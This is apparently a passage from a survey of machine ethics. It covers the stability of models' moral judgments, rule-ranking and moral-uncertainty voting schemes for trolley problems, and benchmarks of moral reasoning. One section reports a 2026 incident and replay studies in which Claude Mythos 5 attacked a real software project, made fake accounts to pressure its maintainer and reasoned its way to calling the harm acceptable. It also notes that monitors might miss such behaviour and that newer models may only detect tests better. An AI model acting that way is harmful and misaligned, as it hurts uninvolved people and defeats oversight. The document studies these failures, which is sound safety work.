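Most of the 22 models tested kept to the rules in the original dilemmas. In the changed versions, the models were typically 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rules. Models that followed the rules more strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so a good score there didn't predict stable judgment.

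People shifted too, so this sensitivity isn't necessarily a fault. In a survey of 132 people, the shift was 12 points when family was involved, 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for explicit benefits. Most models responded most strongly to the explicit benefits. Saim and Jiang varied the mood of the person acting, while Sauter and Schirmer varied the distress that the action would relieve. It is reasonable for only the distress to affect people's judgments, so the two studies' findings about emotion need not conflict.

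Sauter and Schirmer could also raise or lower a model's sensitivity by changing its internal activity. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. Somebody would then have to decide how much a stranger's life should count compared with a relative's, a question the earlier surveys had left open.

Models' verdicts on moral dilemmas typically vary from one attempt to the next, even when the wording stays the same. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should check whether an agent has a coherent policy before asking whether it is the right one.

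### When a model judges correctly and acts otherwise

Even stable and accurate judgments would not be enough if they didn't guide a model's actions. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The agents often failed to act accordingly, especially when doing so would lower their payoffs.

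Stronger evidence comes from the July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

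Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack with simulated tools so that it could not hurt anyone. They started from the model's own summary of its work, just before it submitted the code, and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some runs the model carried on with its task, and in others it answered questions about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

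With about four added facts about the harm, Mythos 5's output described the attack as harmful and out of bounds more often than not. With all 16, the model still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 per cent). This is a reason to state a hard constraint outright instead of relying on a model to infer it, although the explicit ban still failed too often to be a good constraint.

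One possible explanation is that the model didn't consider the harm unless somebody asked. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about its training to confirm this.

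They also found signs of motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Ordinary mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion.

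A designer might respond by having a separate judge check each action before the agent takes it. That would help with an agent that never considers the harm, but a judge that relied on the agent's account could accept the same bad arguments. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in an earlier incident at Anthropic, a monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour for this reason.

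Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, including Mythos 5.

These replays all began from a single incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 different simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent. GPT-5.5 never did, but its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of its task, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller.

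Anthropic's newer models tried to deliver the code much less often, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But they were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to identify the challenge as a possible test of their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models' behaviour had improved or they had only become better at detecting tests.

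## When norms or theories conflict: rank them or let them vote

An agent that recognised every harm would still need a way to choose when avoiding one harm means causing another. Engineers can rank the norms in advance or, if they are unsure which moral theory is right, give each theory some influence over the decision. Researchers have tried both designs on small trolley problems.

### A chain of norms

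Rosen and colleagues define a norm by four things. A label names a pattern of behaviour, such as harming somebody by pushing them. A function measures how far a policy shows that pattern, from 0 to 1. A number called the force gives the norm's rank, and no two norms may share a force. The designer also states whether the norm requires or forbids the pattern. If it forbids the pattern, the policy's score is 1 minus the measured amount.

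A Morality Chain lists the norms from the highest force to the lowest. To combine the marks into one score, the program starts at the bottom of the chain, where the weight is 1, and works upwards:

weight = (sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

Here β (beta) is the smallest difference that should count. With β at 0.01, the two norms in the earlier example get weights of (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200 and 1. A third norm ranked above them would get 20,200, and the top norm in a chain of six would get about 20.8 billion. The forces affect only the norms' order, so forces of 2 and 1 produce the same weights as 90 and 1.

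The table applies both orders to that example, leaving out the small added risk. The mark for minimising harm is 1 minus one-fifth of the number of deaths.

| Option | Mark for no personal harm | Mark for minimising harm | Score with "no personal harm" first | Score with "minimise harm" first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (five die) | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Throw the switch (three die) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
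| Push a bystander (one dies) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Swapping the order of the two norms changes the best option from the switch to the push. When "no personal harm" comes first, an agent that lets all five die still scores 0.995, only 0.002 below the best option. A score close to 1 is therefore almost useless for judging how many people died.

"Personal harm" here means harm by pushing. An agent could throw a switch that sends the trolley into a man on the loop, using his body to stop it, without breaking the norm. The chain is therefore closer to the finding about personal force than to the doctrine of double effect.

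### Five learners in the trolley worlds

MoralityGym has 98 problems set in small grids. The agent can walk, pull levers, and push people, animals or robots. It typically earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 if a trolley hits it. Rosen and colleagues scored agents against four chains. The simplest ranks minimising harm to humans first, then to animals, then to robots. Another adds a ban on pushing each kind of victim, ranked just above minimising harm to that kind. The other two are versions of these that also require the agent to protect itself.

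The table summarises the 14 combinations of chain and world for which they report scores.

| Agent | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.45 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| Trained only for points | 0.23 | 0.019 | 0.520 |
| Limit on moral cost, enforced by a penalty that adjusts itself | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.764 |
| Limit on moral cost, built into each training step | 0.74 | 0.470 | 0.906 |
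| Points minus a fixed weight times the moral cost | 0.91 | 0.786 | 0.996 |

The weighted cost beat both kinds of limit in all 14 combinations. One possible reason is that Rosen and colleagues set the limit to zero. In the case with the switch and the push, somebody dies whatever the agent does, so no policy can meet that limit.

In one world where the agent can sacrifice itself, the random agent scored 0.955 and the better of the two constrained learners scored 0.849. In another such world, the scores were 0.818 and 0.792. The highest-ranked relevant norm in both worlds is a ban on pushing. An agent that moves at random probably seldom pushes anyone, so it scores well on the top norm without preventing any deaths. The metric doesn't distinguish between an agent that refrains from pushing and one that never learns how to. The best learner's 0.996 in the first world is also less impressive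 given that the random agent scored 0.955. Rosen and colleagues also report separate scores for each norm, which are more informative than the total.

The moral cost used in training also has a gap. It applies the norm's full weight to the first push in an episode and adds nothing for later pushes. Any extra deaths still count under the lower norm, but once an agent has pushed one person, the ban gives it no further reason not to push another.

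### The price of a strict order

When an agent is unsure what its actions will do, ranking can make it give up a large benefit to avoid a small risk of breaking the higher-ranked norm. With weights of 200 on personal harm and 1 on deaths, a probability p of personal harm lowers the weighted total by 200p, while saving all five people raises it by 1. A risk above 0.5 per cent therefore outweighs five lives. It would also outweigh 5,000 lives, because deaths are scored as a fraction of the worst case. In a true lexical order, any risk above zero would outweigh the lives saved.

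*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot with this problem. Patients call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The robot isn't told how urgent a call is, because patients might then claim that every call was urgent, so it must rely on probabilities. It must answer any high-priority call, but it must recharge if the task is minor and its battery would not last for the job and the trip back to the charger.

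Every call a robot receives has some chance of being an emergency. If the rule about emergencies ranks strictly above the rule about recharging, the robot must answer every call until its battery runs out and it can't help anyone. Baum and colleagues suggest combining each principle's importance with the probability that it applies. If answering an emergency were 1,000 times as important as recharging, the robot would recharge whenever the chance of an emergency was below about one in 1,000. This solves the problem by turning the ranking back into weights, so someone has to decide how much more important one principle is than another.

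Baum and colleagues want explicit principles, not just a calculation of expected utility. Suppose a robot can resuscitate the patient in front of it, but will then be stranded without power when other patients probably need resuscitating. Maximising expected utility could mean leaving the patient to go and recharge. Baum and colleagues argue that people who saw a robot leave a dying patient would not trust it.

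Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a chain without ties can't represent tragic dilemmas, in which two norms have equal force. Baum and colleagues allow ties, and the robot may do only what all the tied principles permit. If one principle permits only answering and the other permits only recharging, no action is permitted, and Baum and colleagues set aside the question of what the robot should do.

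### Probabilities for moral theories

To rank norms, a designer has to know which one comes first, but moral theories disagree about whether a ban on pushing should outrank saving lives. A designer who is unsure which theory is right can instead assign each one a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with the credences adding up to 1.

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a rule for combining theories whose values can be compared. The agent should maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how good an action is according to a theory:

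expected choiceworthiness = sum over theories of (credence × choiceworthiness under that theory)

An agent can treat moral theories the way expected utility treats outcomes, multiplying an action's value under each theory by its credence in that theory and adding the results. Suppose it has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontological (rule-based) theory, and must decide whether to push one person to their death to save five. Pushing is worth +4 under utilitarianism because it saves four net lives, and doing nothing is worth 0 under both theories. If pushing is worth −100 under the deontological theory, the total is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 100 = −37.6, and the agent does nothing. If it is worth −1, the total is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, and the agent pushes.

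The answer flips at −6, but the theory gives no basis for choosing one side of −6 over the other. It implies only that pushing is the worse of the two options, which −1 expresses as well as −100. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) found the same problem in a simulated switch case. Changing the deontological value of throwing the switch from −1 to −10 strongly affected what the agent did, although both numbers represent the same preferences.

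Theories with very low credence can also determine the decision. At a credence of 0.01, a theory that assigns pushing a value of −1,000 subtracts 10 points, more than utilitarianism adds. An absolute ban would require a value of minus infinity, and then any credence above zero would rule out pushing. The hospital robot has the same problem, except that the doubt there is about an emergency rather than a theory.

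### A common scale

Variance normalisation is one way to remove the arbitrary scale. For each theory, the program subtracts the options' average value from each option's value, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far the values spread. In the example, doing nothing becomes −1 and pushing becomes +1 under utilitarianism. Under the deontological theory, doing nothing becomes +1 and pushing becomes −1, whether pushing was originally worth −100 or −1. Pushing then scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and doing nothing scores −0.2, so the agent pushes.

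With a single choice between two options, however, every theory that isn't indifferent gives them scores of +1 and −1. The theory with the higher credence therefore always wins, even if the choice matters very little according to that theory and a great deal according to the other.

Ecoffet and Lehman extended the method to agents that make many decisions. Their version, which they call variance voting, averages the variance of each theory's scores over all the situations the agent meets, then divides the scores by the square root of that average. A theory therefore has more influence in situations where more is at stake by its own standards.

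In their version of the switch case, X people are on the main track, where X varies between 1 and 10. Under utilitarianism, pulling the switch is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −X. Under the deontological theory, the values are −1 and 0. They also tested a version with an extra "doomsday" option that harms a great many people. It is worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the deontological theory, so it is the worst option under both. If we treat each episode as a single choice, their formula gives the following results.

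| People on the main track | Credence in utilitarianism needed to throw the switch | Credence needed when "doomsday" is available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The number of people now matters, as it should. But adding an option that nobody wants makes the agent much less willing to throw the switch. The −300 greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian values, so dividing by that spread almost eliminates the difference between one death and five. The trained agents showed the same effect. Deleting "doomsday" would be easy here because another option is better under both theories, but Ecoffet and Lehman don't see how to generalise that remedy to more complicated cases.

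They connect the failure to a theorem the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. It shows that, under a few conditions, a voting rule that doesn't use chance can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options only if it lets one voter decide everything. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences, but irrelevant options can affect its result.

### Bargaining and budgets

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different procedure, the moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to our credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. If 60 of 100 delegates were utilitarians, they could win every vote and would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. The utilitarians might then settle for the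 switch instead of the push, in return for support on something they care about more. The proposal is a thought experiment, and a programmer would have to specify how the bargaining works.

Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, Nash voting, has some of the same features but no negotiation. A separate learning program represents each theory, and every program starts with the same voting budget. At every step, each program casts votes of any size for or against each action, and these votes are deducted from its budget. The system multiplies each program's votes by the credence of its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Each program learns to vote in the way that gets the best results for its own theory.

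In the ordinary switch case, the theory with the higher credence determined the choice, however many people were on the track. Each program faced only one decision that mattered, so it gained nothing by saving any of its voting budget. When the agent faced two switch cases in a row, without knowing how many people would be at risk in the second, the programs saved votes if the first case was minor, so the number of people at risk had some effect on the outcome.

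Another test had three options, with these values:

| Theory | Push | Throw the switch (two die) | Do nothing (X die) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The switch is a compromise because it is close to the best option under both theories. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it. Each program put all its votes on the option its theory rated highest, and the program whose theory had the higher credence won. The programs sometimes compromised if they had been trained without information about which theory the other program represented. Variance voting finds the compromise more easily because it uses the theories' actual values, so no program can exaggerate them. With five people on the main track and no other situations to average over, it chooses the switch whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 0.25 and 0.75.

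These experiments show the direction of the effects better than their size. The worlds were tiny grids, Ecoffet and Lehman ran each version only once, and Nash voting often failed to settle into a stable strategy.

They also considered picking one theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and doing what it recommends. This lottery can't choose a compromise unless some theory ranks it first. It is also dangerous. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent recommends shutting down the internet for ever. An agent that drew a new theory for each decision would have about a 63 per cent chance of shutting it down within 1,000 decisions.

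### Where the credences come from

Ecoffet and Lehman assume that the designer sets the credences, perhaps after surveying the people affected. But a survey measures how popular a theory is, not how likely it is to be correct, which is what a credence is supposed to represent. A designer who uses survey results as credences is again aggregating people's opinions, with all the difficulties this raised in kidney exchange.

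The programs were trained with many different credences, so a designer can change the setting later without retraining. This is useful if a good argument changes the designer's mind, but it would also let a manufacturer with worse motives change how a machine treats people by adjusting one number.

The list of theories matters as much as the credences, because a theory that isn't on the list has no influence. Dividing up a theory can also change the result. Suppose the credences are 0.4 for deontology and 0.6 for utilitarianism, each theory has a voting budget equal to its credence, and a vote of size v uses v² of that budget. Deontology can then cast √0.4 ≈ 0.63 votes and utilitarianism √0.6 ≈ 0.77, so the agent throws the switch. If the designer instead lists two kinds of deontology that agree about this case, each with a credence of 0.2, together they can cast 2 × √0.2 ≈ 0.89 votes, and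 the agent does nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence afterwards.

No voting method corrects a badly described theory. In the test with three options, the deontological theory consisted of the numbers −4, −1 and 0. Normalisation removes their overall scale but not the ratios between them. If pushing were worth −1.5 instead of −4, the theory would still rank the options in the same order, but with five people on the main track, variance voting would choose the compromise only for credences in utilitarianism between about 0.48 and 0.58. So the programmer who writes the −4 has considerable influence over the decision, even if everyone agrees on the credences.

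### Theories as strategies

A designer might not need to choose between theories if each one suits different circumstances. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, argue that moral theories are strategies for reasoning with limited time and computing power. An agent has to decide how many people and relationships to consider, which they call breadth, and how many steps ahead to follow the consequences, which they call depth. They model the cost as:

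cost = αb + βbHᵖ

Here b is breadth, H is depth, and α, β and p are constants, with p at least 1. (This β is unrelated to the one in Morality Chains.) If p is 1 and the first term is small, an agent with a fixed budget can look only half as far ahead when it considers twice as many people.

On this view, utilitarianism uses most of the agent's limited computation for breadth, adding up the welfare of as many people as possible. Contractualism, in this version, considers a few people in depth and chooses the action that is best for whoever does worst. Deontological rules save computation by excluding most actions before the agent evaluates them. In virtue ethics, the agent computes in advance by forming habits that need no calculation when it acts.

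They illustrate the trade-off with a social network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can sanction just the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads slowly through the network. The table gives each policy's total welfare, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Also sanction the connector |
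|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, which is a mistake in the long run. Too little breadth leads to the same mistake, because a program that treats the extremists and the connector as one group can't sanction only the extremists, however far ahead it looks.

The example shows convincingly that people with the same values can disagree because they reason within different limits. It is much weaker evidence that moral theories differ in this way. Kanwal and colleagues keep one measure of welfare fixed, and so assume much of what the theories dispute. The choice between the switch and the push takes almost no computation, because there are only three options and their results are known, yet utilitarians and deontologists still disagree about it. A deontologist with unlimited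 computing power would presumably still refuse to push. Kanwal and colleagues call their descriptions of the theories caricatures and accept that some disagreement is about what welfare is.

### Which theories language models use

If a designer wanted language models to represent the theories in a moral parliament, the models would have to reason well within each one. *MoReBench* (2025) tested this with 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Each prompt specified which theory to use, and a second model checked the reasoning against criteria written by experts in moral philosophy. On average, the models met 65.9 per cent of the criteria for Kantian ethics and 64.8 per cent for utilitarianism. They did worse on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0) and on contractarianism (56.7), which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Scores varied far more between models than between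 theories, ranging from 27.9 to 74.7 per cent on virtue ethics.

The researchers describe this as partiality towards certain theories. But the prompt specified the theory, so the gap is better evidence of skill than of preference. The gap would still matter in a parliament, where the delegate for virtue ethics would argue its case less well than the delegate for utilitarianism. The models date from 2025, so the gap may well be narrower in current ones.

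*MoReBench* also has 1,000 general dilemmas with more than 23,000 criteria. Models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at weighing considerations against each other, the skill needed when norms conflict. The criteria don't seem to favour either side of a dilemma. Experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sides averaged scores of 0.53 and 0.55.

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* gave models 640 crash dilemmas to see which moral theories they use when not told which to apply. A second model sorted their reasons into 16 types, half of them consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half deontological, such as treating everyone equally. About 53 per cent of the models' reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned before deciding, compared with about 62 per cent when they decided first and explained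 afterwards. On average, the earlier reasoning was therefore deontological only in comparison with the later explanations, although the paper's abstract describes it as tending to favour deontological principles.

The mix of reasons also depended on the case. Models gave more consequentialist reasons when one group was larger and more deontological ones when the groups were equal. Their reasoning before a decision was mostly consequentialist in dilemmas about age and mostly deontological in dilemmas about gender. A designer who inferred a model's credences from its explanations would therefore get different numbers depending on the cases used and on whether the explanations came before or after the choice.
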